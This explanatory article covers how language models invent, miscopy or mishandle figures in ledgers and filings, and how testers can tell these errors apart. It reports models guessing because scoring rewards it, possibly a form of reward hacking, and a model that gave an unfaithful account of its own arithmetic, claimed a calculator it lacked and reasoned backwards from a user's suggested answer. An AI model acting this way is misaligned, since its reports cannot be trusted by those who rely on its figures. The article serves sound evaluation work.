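# Invented Figures and Procedural Mistakes: How Language Models Err on Financial Records, and How to Check Their Work

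## What can go wrong when a language model processes financial records?

A language model is a computer program, trained on very large amounts of text, that writes by predicting what comes next. Accountants and companies now use these models to extract figures from annual reports, post entries in a company's books and compare those books with the bank's records. Someone usually relies on the resulting numbers, but a model may make up a figure, copy a real one incorrectly or do the wrong thing with correct figures. These mistakes can look alike on the page, but a check that catches one kind can miss another.

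### Models, tools and agents

A language model writes text in tokens, each of which may be a word, part of a word or a few digits. The model computes a probability for every possible next token from the text it has so far (its context). The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. The model produces an amount such as 4,934.90 in the same way as the words around it. Training makes the model likely, often very likely, to write the right digits when a bank statement is in its context, but no step in this process compares the digits with the statement. Many financial systems use retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a company's documents for relevant passages and places them in the context before the model answers.

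Newer models also write out their working. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes "reasoning systems", which spend extra computing power on intermediate steps before giving a final answer and which perform better, particularly in mathematics, coding and science. Such a model can list the payments on a statement and add them one at a time. That should help with the addition, but it helps less if the model misidentifies which payments belong in the total.

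An agent is a large language model (LLM) with tools. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines agents as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop". A tool is any outside function the model can call, such as a query to the accounting system, a calculator, or a command that posts an entry. The model writes a request, ordinary software carries it out, the result goes back into the context, and the model chooses its next step. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) uses a stricter definition, in which an agent also plans and works with little to no human oversight.

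*APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) tests models as agents on 160 tasks in ten simulated workplaces, each with an accounting system, spreadsheets and PDFs. The models had to reconcile accounts, accrue expenses, post transactions and produce reports. In July 2026, no model got more than 2.6% of the tasks right on all eight of its attempts, or more than 21.5% right on at least one.

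### The bookkeeping

A ledger is the full record of a business's transactions, sorted into accounts such as bank, rent, wages and sales. Under double entry, bookkeepers record every transaction in at least two accounts, with equal total debits and credits. When a company pays 1,500.00 in rent, the journal entry (the set of lines that records the transaction) debits the rent account by 1,500.00 and credits the bank account by the same amount. If total debits and total credits differ, there is an error, but the totals can also agree when an entry is wrong, such as one that records the rent under wages.

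Accrual accounting records income and costs in the period they belong to, regardless of when the cash moves. If a company uses electricity in March and pays for it in April, the bookkeeper accrues the cost by posting the expense in March against a liability. A correct ledger and a correct bank statement for the same month will therefore often disagree. At the month-end close, accountants explain these differences, post any missing accruals and corrections, produce the month's reports and lock the period against further entries.

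Listed companies also publish their accounts. In the United States, they file an annual report, the 10-K, with the Securities and Exchange Commission and tag the figures in a machine-readable format called XBRL (eXtensible Business Reporting Language). A tag links a number to a named concept, such as revenue, and to a company, a period and a unit, so a program can find one year's revenue in dollars without interpreting the page layout. Tagged filings are useful for testing models because the correct figures are public and easy to extract.

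### One month at the bank

A short bank statement is enough to show most of what can happen.

| Entry | Amount |
|---|---:|
| Opening balance | 10,000.00 |
| Receipt from customer | +4,200.00 |
| Rent | −1,500.00 |
| Software | −89.90 |
| Supplier | −1,260.00 |
| Supplier refund | +315.00 |
| Wages | −2,400.00 |
| Closing balance | 9,265.10 |

The task is to report the month's spending net of refunds. The four payments total 5,249.90. The supplier refunded 315.00, which is recorded in the ledger as a credit to the account that the purchase debited, so it reduces spending. The 4,200.00 from the customer is income and isn't counted. The correct answer is 4,934.90.

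Language models can make three kinds of error when processing financial records. An *invented figure* is a number in the output that is not in the records and that the model did not calculate from them. A *copying error* is a real figure reproduced incorrectly, for example with swapped digits, a missing minus sign or the wrong scale. A *procedural error* is a wrong result reached from real figures because a step was wrong, missing or misapplied.

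| Answer | What happened | Kind of error |
|---:|---|---|
| 5,249.90 | The model ignored the refund | Procedural |
| 5,564.90 | The model added the refund as if it were spending | Procedural |
| 4,845.00 | The model dropped the software row | Procedural |
| 5,294.90 | The model read 1,260 as 1,620 | Copying |
| 5,120.00 | No combination of rows gives this total | Invented |

The last line holds because every transaction on the statement except the software payment is a multiple of 15: 4,200 is 280 × 15, 1,500 is 100 × 15, 1,260 is 84 × 15, 315 is 21 × 15 and 2,400 is 160 × 15. Adding or subtracting these always gives another multiple of 15, and 5,120 is not one, since 341 × 15 is 5,115. Including the software payment of 89.90 would give a total ending in .90 or .10. Including the opening or closing balance does not work either, because the other five transactions would then have to supply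 an amount that is not a multiple of 15, includes cents, or exceeds their sum of 9,675.00.

This rules out a sum of correctly copied whole rows, but not a combination of mistakes. A model that leaves out the software, ignores the refund and misreads 1,260 as 1,220 gets exactly 5,120.00. Similarly, a model can also produce 5,294.90 by ignoring the refund, reaching 5,249.90 and then swapping two digits when writing it down. The final number narrows down the possible causes but doesn't always identify the right one, so testers also look at a model's working or change the records and run the task again.

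### The same errors in real filings and ledgers

Published tests on harder material have found all three kinds of error. In *FAITH*, Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2025) took 10-K filings from large American companies, blanked out one number at a time in management's discussion of the results, and had models restore it from the tables and the surrounding text. A common error was copying a number at the wrong scale, such as "$150" where the filing had "$150 million". For Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, correcting this mistake alone would have raised the share of right values from 37.0% to 57.7%.

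A procedural error from the same test shows that a wrong step can look reasonable. A fund had acquired 90% of a venture that had bought a shopping centre for $62.1 million, and the models had to fill in the price of the fund's stake. Two leading models of 2025, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, multiplied 62.1 by 0.90 and answered $55.9 million. But the venture had borrowed most of the purchase money. A table in the filing listed one investor's share of the debt as $7.2 million for an 18.1% holding, which implies about $39.7 million of debt in all. That leaves $22.4 million of equity, and 90% of it is $20.2 million, the correct answer. Both models copied their figures accurately and multiplied them correctly, but they failed to subtract the debt first.

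Procedural mistakes also outnumber invented figures in newer work on posting entries. *Crypto Accounting Bench* (2026) tested whether models could turn evidence of crypto-asset transactions into complete journal entries. Counting the best of three attempts, asset quantities were right in 100.0% of cases and amounts in 97.8%, but no model got more than 56.78% of the entries fully right. Most of the remaining errors were wrong choices of account and missing lines, so a search for made-up numbers would have found few of them.

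A model can also invent an input and then use it in a calculation. *FinChain* (2025), a test of step-by-step financial reasoning, describes a model that wrote "Assume 500M shares" when the problem gave no such number, then valued the company at $33.74 billion. That value is also invented by the definition above, because it does not follow from the records. The answer also contains a procedural error. The formula it shows multiplies earnings per share by the price-to-earnings ratio, which gives the price of one share, not the value of the company.

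### What researchers mean by "hallucination"

Much of the literature calls all of these errors hallucinations. In ordinary use, a hallucination is something made up, but research on financial AI more often uses the word for any output that the source documents do not support, including a miscopied or miscalculated number. *FinGround* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) includes in its hallucination rate every claim that the evidence contradicts or cannot confirm, so an invented metric and a miscalculated profit margin count equally. Zhang and colleagues present both the lost "million" and the forgotten debt as hallucinations. *K-FinHallu* (Cho, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a test built on Korean financial documents, may use the word most broadly. It applies the term even when a model declines to answer a question that the documents do answer, although such a response contains no figure.

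Using "hallucination" for any wrong answer is reasonable when the aim is to protect the person relying on it. A wrong revenue figure does them the same harm however it arose, and a filter only needs to accept or reject each answer. But readers can mistake a hallucination rate for a rate of invention. *Detecting AI Hallucinations in Finance* (2025) gives approximate shares for the hallucinations in its dataset: 35% wrong numbers, 25% swapped names, 25% contradictions and 15% fabrications. These shares don't show how many figures were invented. In the example of a wrong number, the answer is $94.2 billion where the evidence has $81.8 billion, and the model could have made up the 94.2 or taken it from the wrong row or year. The fabrications also include acquisitions as well as metrics, so their share doesn't measure invented figures either.

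Finer categories do not necessarily help, because researchers base them on other distinctions. In *FRED*, Tan, Huang and Wu (2025) sort hallucinations into six types. Their "numerical" type combines procedural and copying errors, since it includes misapplied formulas, misread data and wrong rounding, while invented data falls under "unverifiable". *Fin-RATE* (2026), a test on company filings, defines numeric hallucinations as fabricated values that contradict the evidence or values absent from it. Read literally, this definition makes it hard to tell where a simple copying error belongs.

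Some work distinguishes invented figures from procedural mistakes. *FinSAgent* (2026), a system for answering questions about filings, puts fabricated numbers in one group of errors, and rounding errors and figures from the wrong fiscal period in another. *FinChain* separates hallucinated steps from faulty computation, and reports that stronger models fail mainly through arithmetic slips and misapplied formulas, while weaker ones also produce many more steps with no basis in the problem. Li and Liu's *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails* (2026) treats calculating correctly and avoiding amounts that the source does not support as separate abilities, and argues that training can improve the first while damaging the second. Practitioners seem to find the distinction natural too. ICAEW's *How to identify AI errors in financial models* (2026), a checklist from the English and Welsh institute of chartered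 accountants, lists "error and hallucination" separately in its warning, and many of its items concern procedure, such as formulas that change from one month of a forecast to the next.

### Why the distinction matters for checking

A reviewer who searches the records for the source of each figure in an answer can catch invented and misread figures but miss procedural mistakes. The search fails for 5,120.00, because no row has that amount and no sum of rows gives it, and for the misread 1,620, because the statement has no such payment. But it succeeds for every figure in the working behind the answer 5,564.90. The rent, software, supplier, refund and wages amounts are all on the statement, copied correctly, and they add up to 5,564.90. The only error is adding an amount that should be subtracted, which a search for sources doesn't check. The shopping-centre answer also passes, since the $62.1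 million and the 90% are both in the filing. A figure from the wrong year passes most easily, because the reported number itself is in the records.

A checker has to test the calculation as well as the source to catch these errors. Guo and colleagues compared two automatic checkers on 200 claims that involved a calculation. A general-purpose checker, which splits an answer into single statements and looks for support for each, caught 57% of the errors. Their own checker, which works out the implied formula and recomputes the result from the table cells, caught all of them. The two checkers differed in other ways, so recomputation may not explain the whole gap. The answers also came from GPT-4o and GPT-3.5, which are both old by now. However, they also found that general-purpose checking failed on ratios and margins even when it had the correct passage, which suggests that the problem is in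 the reasoning rather than the search.

A test with planted errors had similar results. In *Beyond Binary Detection*, Chen, Zhu and Wang (2026) had a model write nine types of wrong answers to questions about company filings, then used a language model to detect the errors. The detector missed 6.8% of the numerical errors, which mostly changed just one number in the answer, and 38.2% of the reasoning errors.

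## Why do models invent some figures and mishandle others?

A language model can invent an amount for an invoice it has never seen, and it can misread or incorrectly add amounts in its input. Researchers have traced some of the causes by examining models' internal workings or changing their training. Explanations for dropped table rows and misapplied accounting rules rest more on inference from how the models work.

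### Filling a gap with likely text

During pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns only to predict the next token, so afterwards it continues whatever text it receives. Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) gives an example from the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku. When researchers ran it as a plain text predictor on the words "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", it continued with "Pickleball". A sport nearly always follows such words, so the model is likely to name one even when it has no information about the person.

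Similarly, an amount should follow the words "Invoice 4417 came to". If the invoice is in the context, its amount is usually by far the most likely continuation. If the invoice is missing, the model still computes a probability for every token, and the software still picks one.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, prove that pretraining leads to errors of this kind even when every statement in the training text is true. Their proof compares writing statements with judging them. Take a list that is half valid statements and half random errors, and accept a statement if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible errors. If |V| is the number of valid statements, then:

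error rate in writing ≥ 2 × (error rate in judging) − |V|/|E| − δ

Here δ is the difference between the total probability the model gives the accepted statements and their share of the training text. Ordinary pretraining keeps δ small. For birthdays, |V|/|E| is also small, since each person has 364 wrong dates. No pattern separates right dates from wrong ones, so the model can't tell whether a birthday it hasn't seen is right, and the inequality implies that it must also write wrong ones. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% wrong.

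Most amounts in a private ledger are harder still, because they never appear in the training text. But the theorem doesn't cover how often a model ignores a figure that is in its context, and it doesn't make invention unavoidable. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program that answered only from a database and a calculator, and otherwise replied "I don't know", would never invent anything.

### Why later training does not remove the guesses

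After pretraining, developers train the model to answer questions and follow instructions (post-training), and compare versions by test scores. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues examined ten well-known tests, and only one gave any credit for admitting uncertainty.

Suppose a model is asked for the amount of an invoice it has not seen, and its best guess has a 10% chance of being right. If a right answer scores 1 point, and a wrong answer or no answer scores 0, guessing scores 0.10 points on average. Under this rule, guessing scores better than declining whenever the chance of being right is above zero. If a wrong answer instead loses L points, a guess with probability p of being right scores p − (1 − p)L on average, which is positive only when p is above L/(1 + L). With a penalty of 3 points, the threshold is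 75%, and the 10% guess loses 2.6 points on average.

Real scores show the same effect. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, answered 24% correctly and 75% wrongly, and almost never declined. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and declined the rest. By accuracy alone, o4-mini is slightly better. If each correct answer earned one point and each error lost one, o4-mini would score −51 per hundred questions and gpt-5-thinking-mini −4.

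*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a 2026 version of the argument in *Nature*, adds an experiment on four leading models of late 2025. Each model answered the SimpleQA questions twice and declined if its two answers disagreed. For GPT-5, accuracy fell from 49% to 42%, while the published scores imply that errors fell from 44% to 14%. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected this change. Stating the scoring rule in the question was not enough to stop the models from guessing. At penalties of 3 and 9 points per error, all four still scored below zero without the two-answer check, so they would have done better by declining every question.

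This shows that common tests reward guessing, but not that the reward causes invention. Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *Incentives or Ontology?*, reject the incentive account. They argue that a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, must always produce a next token and has no internal means of detecting that a claim lacks support. In their view, incentives change only the style of the output, and reliable answers need an external program that checks each claim and blocks those it can't confirm. But "I don't know" is also a series of tokens, so having to produce text does not prevent a model from declining to answer. Their results show that an external checker can block false answers, but not how far different training could reduce them.

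Researchers disagree mainly about whether models carry any usable signal that an answer is missing, and experiments suggest that they do. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested ten small models on questions with and without enough information to answer them, including some with a supporting document removed. Just before the first word of each response, they compared the model's score for the most likely token that would begin an answer with its score for the most likely token that would begin a refusal. For a pair of questions, one answerable and one not, the difference between these scores identified which was which about 81% of the time on average. Yet the models still scored answering above declining on 27% of the unanswerable questions. Some components early in the network shifted the scores towards answering, and some later ones shifted them back, but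 often too weakly.

The Transformer Circuits Thread study found a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. It describes the network's activity in terms of features, which are patterns that respond to something recognisable, such as a familiar name. When a user asks a question, features that lead to "I apologize, but I cannot" are active by default, and features for familiar people and topics suppress them. When the researchers artificially boosted the "known answer" features, the model again named a sport for Michael Batkin. It also credited the well-known AI researcher Andrej Karpathy with a paper he didn't write, apparently because his name was familiar, even without a known answer. A famous company's name could have the same effect in a financial question if the model has seen a lot of text about the company but not the figure the user wants. This is an inference, since the study did not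 test company accounts.

Two studies also provide some direct evidence on training. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that moderate rewards for "I don't know" significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) tested preregistered predictions on 900 questions with models at different stages of training. The rate of invented citations was 4.8% before post-training and 56.7% after it. Asking for citations also raised invention sharply in post-trained models but not in pretrained ones. Based on the incentive account, Naboulsi had predicted that invention would rise most where the incentive to invent was greatest, but it did not. The models may simply have learned to supply whatever the user requests. Naboulsi's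 answer to the title's question is "possibly, but not proven", and the test covered citations rather than amounts. Still, either explanation is a reason to worry about a compulsory "amount" field in an extraction form.

### How models read and copy numbers

Copying errors can start with the way software splits numbers into tokens. *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026) reports that Qwen models use one token per digit, while newer Llama models and OpenAI's open models have a separate token for every number of one, two or three digits. Llama 3.1 groups digits in threes from the left, according to *IGC* (2025), which presents a method for building a calculator into that model. It therefore splits 4934 into 493 and 4, and 49340 into 493 and 40. The token 493 stands for 4,930 in the first number and 49,300 in the second, so its value depends on how many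 digits follow.

The scheme also changes how many wrong tokens it takes to swap two digits. Turning 1260 into 1620 takes two wrong tokens in a model that writes one digit per token, but only one in a model that writes 126 and then 0. This difference alone doesn't establish whether such swaps are more common with longer tokens.

Experiments show that the way a model splits numbers into tokens affects its arithmetic. *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision* (2026) trained small models from scratch on three-digit additions, varying only how they split the numbers. The split affected performance mainly through the tokens the model had to write, rather than those it read. The best way to split numbers is less clear. *Value-Aware Numerical Representations* cites controlled experiments that favour single digits, while *The Effect of Scripts and Formats on LLM Numeracy* (2026) cites work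 in which very fragmented numbers made reasoning harder. The latter paper also found that one of the formats it tested left some models' accuracy unchanged or better, consistent with earlier evidence that correctly placed commas help. Most other formats lowered accuracy.

Writing a number out digit by digit can partly make up for a poor split into chunks. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", which models receive in chunks such as D, EEP, SEE and K. In ten trials, it answered 2 or 3. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, spelled the word letter by letter and correctly answered 1. A model that writes out the digits of two amounts could compare them in the same way.

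When copying a long table, the model also has to keep its place. Some components of language models, called induction heads, help copy text by finding an earlier occurrence of the current token and repeating what followed it. Suppose a statement has a payment of 89.90 on the 3rd and another on the 17th. If the model copies the first payment but matches it with the second, it continues from the row after the second payment and drops everything in between. This is a plausible cause of missing rows, inferred from the copying mechanism. Even rare errors add up in a long table. If a model copies each row correctly 99.9% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets all of a 500-row table right only about 61% of the time.

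Scanning a page removes some of the structure that would help a model read it. The model receives either text from character-recognition software or an image converted into tokens, and it must work out from the layout which number belongs to which row and column. Brackets may show that a number is negative, or only its position in the "paid out" column may show this. The scale may appear only once, in a line such as "$ in millions" above the table. If software splits the document between that line and the rows, the model can copy every digit correctly and still get the scale wrong, as models often did in Zhang and colleagues' test. A model can also get the scale wrong when the heading is in view.

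### How a model adds

A model that answers immediately has to do any addition inside the network. The Transformer Circuits Thread study traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One path approximates the sum, with features for "near 36" and "near 60" leading to a feature for a sum near 92. Another path uses the last digits, since a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a sum ending in 5. Together they give 95. The researchers also tested the last-digit path on a journal citation in which the model had to work out the year. Replacing the "6 + 9" feature with a "9 + 9" feature changed the predicted year from 1995 to 1998, which is evidence that this path affects the answer.

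Other models may add differently. Kantamneni and Tegmark, in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found that three mid-sized models represent numbers along a helix, and propose that the models add by rotating it, like the hand of a clock. But last digits seem to matter in other models too. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) used simple classifiers to predict remainders from models' internal representations of numbers up to 999. For GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, the classifiers were almost perfect for remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10, which depend only on the last digit, but no better than chance for 3, 7 and 9.

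A wrong result can therefore still have some of the right digits or properties. *Close enough?* (2026) examined multiplication by a small model, Qwen3.5-2B. When the model got the tens digit wrong, the digit was still correctly odd or even 92.7% of the time, compared with 44.4% by chance. The model was also less accurate on multiplications that needed more carrying.

Larger models have trouble with carrying too. *AI-rithmetic* (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on additions of increasing length, and all three did poorly on long numbers. Two kinds of mistake accounted for 87.9%, 62.9% and 92.4% of their errors, respectively. In one, the model misaligned the numbers and added digits from different columns, possibly because digits are grouped into tokens. In the other, it carried when a column came to 9 or failed to carry when it came to 10. These carrying errors appeared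 largely independent of each other. If the model has a chance p of making one at each of n such borderline columns, it gets them all right with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which is about 82% for p = 1% and n = 20. Ordinary ledger amounts are much shorter, but adding a long list of them involves many such sums.

Models also use their arithmetic when nobody has asked for a sum. The "6 + 9" feature in Claude 3.5 Haiku was active on a table of monthly costs, where $35,820 followed $26,880. Anthropic describes the column as rising by $8,970 a month, but that step would give $35,850. The model didn't generate this number, which was already in the text, but it shows how an amount can fit a pattern well enough to look right. If a model filled a gap in a ledger by continuing a column like this, the result could count as either an invented figure or a procedural error.

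A model's account of its own calculation may not match what it did. After adding two numbers to get 95, Claude 3.5 Haiku said it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and added the tens, as taught in school, but researchers had traced a different method inside the model. When asked for the cosine of 23,423, it claimed to have used a calculator, although it had none, and the researchers found no sign of a real calculation. When a user suggested an answer to the cosine problem, the model worked backwards from that answer to an intermediate value that would produce it.

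### What changes when the model runs code

An agent with a code tool can add amounts by writing and running a short program. The model no longer has to rely on approximate sizes or carry digits itself, so addition errors almost disappear, apart from tiny rounding differences if the program stores cents as binary fractions. A reviewer can also check the log of tool calls to see whether a program ran, which the model's own description can't establish.

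The program does exactly what the model wrote, including any mistakes. On the bank statement from the previous section, where spending net of refunds is 4,934.90, four programs could each add perfectly and return a wrong total:

| What the program does | Result |
|---|---:|
| Selects only negative amounts, so the refund drops out | 5,249.90 |
| Removes the signs before adding, so the refund counts as spending | 5,564.90 |
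| Joins payments to invoice lines, so a supplier payment covering two lines counts twice | 6,194.90 |
| Uses 1,620 because the model typed the supplier amount into the code incorrectly | 5,294.90 |

The third program uses a join, which combines two tables by matching a shared value, such as a payment number. If the payment of 1,260.00 settles two invoice lines, the joined table lists the full amount in two rows, so adding that column counts the payment twice. The last program contains a copying error, which the model could have avoided by having the code read the amount from the file.

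These results follow from what the programs do, so they need no experiment, but how often models write such programs has to be measured. Running code should shift the remaining errors towards wrong selections, joins and signs. Existing tests are consistent with this shift but do not isolate the effect of running code. On *BizFinBench.v2* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a test built from questions on a Chinese and US stock-market platform, GPT-5 scored 89.2% on financial calculations but 68.3% on judging whether financial data were accurate. The agents in *APEX-Accounting* had tools and still failed most of their tasks.

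### Right figures, wrong steps

Some procedural errors begin with an ambiguous instruction. "Report the month's spending" could mean the 5,249.90 that left the bank or the 4,934.90 net of refunds. Under accrual accounting, it could also include costs the company has not yet paid. Kalai and colleagues leave such cases out of their theory because the request and the answer alone don't show which meaning the user intended. A model that doesn't ask will probably follow the most common reading in similar text, even if the company's practice differs.

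Unwritten accounting conventions cause the same difficulty. A bank statement shows the supplier's refund as a credit, because the bank now owes the company more. In the company's own ledger, the same 315.00 is a debit to the bank account. A model that copies the word "credit" from the statement into the ledger reverses the sign. Kalai and colleagues also point out that unusual questions, such as whether a pound of feathers or a pound of lead is heavier, can cause errors when they resemble familiar ones. By analogy, a model could apply the usual rule when a company has a valid but unusual policy.

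A model can also stop too early. When Claude 3.5 Haiku completed "(4 + 5) * 3", the features for 4 + 5 both pushed it to say 9 and supplied the 9 for the multiplication. Signs in the text that more steps remained led it to the correct answer, 27. If a model missed such signs in a ledger task, it could calculate a correct subtotal, such as 5,249.90, and report it as the final answer without subtracting the refund. The experiment shows these competing effects in a short calculation, and extending them to a month's accounts is an inference.

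Intermediate results are more likely to be lost in long tasks. A model can use an earlier subtotal only if it is still in the context or a tool can fetch it. Contexts have a limited size, so some agent software summarises older text to make room. If the summary keeps "payments checked" but omits the amount, the model has to recalculate it or write a likely number. If the summary keeps a wrong amount, later steps that need the amount will use the wrong one. In *Large Language Models and Stock Investing*, a working paper from Spain's securities regulator, Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk (2026) had four chatbots score shares each month for ten months. They observed "carryover errors" as well as financial misconceptions and invented or outdated inputs. Their study was about investment advice, and they did not trace these errors to lost or shortened context.

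## How can a tester tell an invented figure from a procedural mistake?

Since a wrong total such as 5,294.90 can have more than one cause, a tester has to examine the run that produced it and then repeat the task with something changed. Each test can mislead, so it is worth using several before deciding on one cause.

### Examining the original run

A tester can start with a figure's provenance, the recorded link from the figure to the source cells and steps that produced it. The tester works backwards from the total and looks up every input in the records. If an input has no source, the model probably invented it. If the records hold nearly the same number, but with two digits swapped or a minus sign missing, the model probably miscopied it. If every input has a source and the total is still wrong, the error is in the procedure.

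Finding the same number in the records doesn't prove that the model took it from there, or even that it means the same thing. Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *One Fact, Many Places*, searched long documents for pages that repeat a given fact. Only 25% of the pages containing the same number or phrase stated the fact. Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk warn that chatbots may cite references that don't exist or misread real ones, so the tester also has to open the cell the model cites.

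An agent also leaves a log of the files it opened, the code it ran and the results. If the agent reports an invoice amount but never opened a file containing that amount, it can't have copied it. If its code selected only negative amounts, the log shows where the refund was dropped. *BIGFINANCEBENCH* (Wang, Meinhardt and colleagues, 2026) graded agents this way on 928 research questions written by finance professionals. Each question came with a list of steps, such as finding the right fiscal year or making a particular adjustment, and two language models checked the log against that list. The graders could give credit for a correct source even when the final answer was wrong.

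A log shows that an agent opened a file, but not that the model used all of it. Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk saw chatbots read only a small part of an attachment. The model can also report a different number from the one its code returned, so the tester should compare the two.

A tester can learn more from a wrong value by working out beforehand what known mistakes would give. For the bank statement, the list would include 5,249.90 for ignoring the refund, 5,564.90 for adding it and 6,194.90 for counting the supplier payment twice. Past errors are a good source of entries. In *LLM-Generated Investment Research Memos Need Validation*, Luo, Gong and colleagues (2026) asked an investment practitioner to read some of the memos closely, because their automatic labels record whether a claim is wrong but not how it went wrong. The practitioner found claims from outside the reporting period, figures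 with the wrong sign or size, values from a neighbouring row, and confusion between similar concepts such as operating cash flow and free cash flow. A tester can calculate the result of most of these mistakes in advance.

The list works only if different mistakes give different answers. Suppose the software had cost 315.00, the same as the refund. A model that left out both would get the right total, because the two mistakes would cancel. The tester should choose amounts that avoid such coincidences.

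### Running the task again

To test for invention directly, the tester can remove the input that the answer needs. If the model still gives an amount for a removed invoice, it may have invented the amount, or it may have found or calculated it from what remains. For example, if the tester deletes the supplier row from the bank statement, the model could still calculate the 1,260.00 from the other rows and the two balances.

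Repeated facts cause the same difficulty in annual reports. Yuan and colleagues found that 14 of 26 questions about financial reports relied on a fact that also appeared outside its marked source. They then covered up facts in documents and asked four models the same questions again. Of the answers that had been correct, 76–94% stayed correct when only the marked source was covered, compared with 20–53% when every known copy was covered. The samples were small (25 to 32 questions per model) and included only questions where a copy existed, but the drop is large. A tester who wants to know whether an answer depends on a fact therefore needs to cover every copy, because covering one shows only whether the answer depends on that copy.

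The test should also let the model decline to answer, because a model that has to fill in a number can't leave it blank. *PhantomFill* (2026) keeps the document and question fixed and varies only the answer form: free prose, fields that accept "insufficient evidence", or compulsory fields. Any systematic difference in invented figures must then come from the form. *PhantomFill* also includes cases where the evidence is present, to catch models that decline every question.

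The question must not supply the missing figure. Madiraju (2026), in *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity*, describes a model that was asked how many settlements the Normans controlled and correctly replied that the passage didn't give the number. When the question first stated that they controlled 12 settlements with 400 inhabitants each, the model calculated a total of 4,800. It could report that a figure was missing, but it still used an unsupported one when the question supplied it. A removal test that mentions no numbers would miss this weakness, while one that mentions them doesn't test for invention.

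Changing an input is often more informative than removing it. If the rent rises by 100.00 and the reported spending doesn't move, the model either didn't use the rent or didn't calculate the total. If spending falls by 100.00, the model has the sign wrong. The main risk is reading too much into one pair of runs, since answers can change by chance. In Yuan and colleagues' experiment, one model, GPT-6.1 Sol, switched between right and wrong answers on 3% of control questions when given identical inputs.

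Repeating the run without any changes helps to measure this variation and to tell the two errors apart. A guess will often differ from run to run, while a misunderstood rule tends to give the same wrong total each time. But a guess can also recur. Some settings make a model choose its most likely token every time, and a small model that Li and Liu trained on financial text inserted the same made-up values, such as "USD 3.3 billion", into summaries of unrelated documents. Particular values appeared in as many as 37–50% of its outputs. A recurring value is therefore only weak evidence of a procedural error unless it also matches a known mistake.

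Finally, the tester can give the model a calculator or a tool for running code. Errors that disappear were probably arithmetic, while those that remain probably come from the choice of inputs, their signs or the formula. The tester has to confirm in the log that the model used the tool and entered the right numbers. The model may also read the records more carefully when it writes code, so a copying error could disappear too.

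All ten agents that Wang and colleagues tested could run code, and they differed mostly in the steps before the calculation. Stronger models more often found the right sources and definitions. Among runs that found all of them, models differed by at most 5.1 percentage points, compared with 49.7 between easy and hard questions. The study had no runs without code, so it doesn't show how many arithmetic errors running code prevented.

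### Diagnosing the five wrong answers

One changed statement can show how a model used every row, if the tester picks the changes well. Suppose the tester raises the rent by 1.00, the software by 3.00, the supplier payment by 9.00, the refund by 27.00, the wages by 81.00 and the customer receipt by 243.00. Because each change is three times the one before, every way of adding, subtracting or leaving out the six rows changes the answer by a different amount. The closing balance becomes 9,441.10, and the correct answer rises by 1 + 3 + 9 + 81 − 27 = 67, from 4,934.90 to 5,001.90.

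If the model makes the same mistake on both statements, the results are as follows:

| First answer | Second answer | Change | Diagnosis |
|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 5,249.90 | 5,343.90 | +94 | The refund's 27 is missing: procedural error |
| 5,564.90 | 5,685.90 | +121 | The model added the 27: procedural error |
| 4,845.00 | 4,909.00 | +64 | The software's 3 is missing: procedural error |
| 5,294.90 | 5,361.90 | +67 | The model used every row correctly, but the total is 360.00 too high both times: copying error |
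| 5,120.00 | 5,120.00 | 0 | No row affected the answer: probably invented |

The second answer also distinguishes between the two explanations of 5,294.90. If the model ignored the refund and then swapped two digits when writing the total, the new answer would be 5,343.90, or that number with another slip in it. If it instead misread 1,260 as 1,620, it would probably either misread 1,269 as 1,629 or get the whole answer right.

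The 5,120.00 total needs more care, because an invented total might also change to another arbitrary number. If the model reached it through the three mistakes in the first section (omitting the software, omitting the refund and misreading 1,260 as 1,220) and repeated them, the new answer would be 5,211.00. Any other figure would make that explanation less likely but wouldn't rule it out, because the model could make different mistakes the second time.

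If the model gives a total of 4,845.00, the tester should check the log before blaming it, because the software that converted the statement into text may have lost the row. In that case, the model added everything it received.

The method assumes that the model uses each row at most once. Counting the supplier payment twice would change the answer by 76, the same amount as subtracting the payment and leaving out the refund. A tester can still tell these mistakes apart by their totals, which are 6,270.90 for the double count and 2,805.90 for the other mistake.

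### Why finding a derivation proves little

Without a list fixed in advance, a tester can still search for a calculation that gives the model's wrong answer, but this is risky because there are so many calculations to try. If the model can add, subtract or leave out each of the six transactions, there are 3⁶ = 729 combinations.

On such a short statement, an exact match is still fairly good evidence. The combinations give at most 364 different positive totals, while there are 976,490 possible amounts up to 9,764.90, the sum of all six. A random amount would match to the cent about 0.04% of the time. But if the tester accepts anything within 5.00, up to 37% of amounts could match. If the tester allows for any one digit being misread, the number of possible calculations rises from 729 to about 145,000, and one of them gives 5,120.00.

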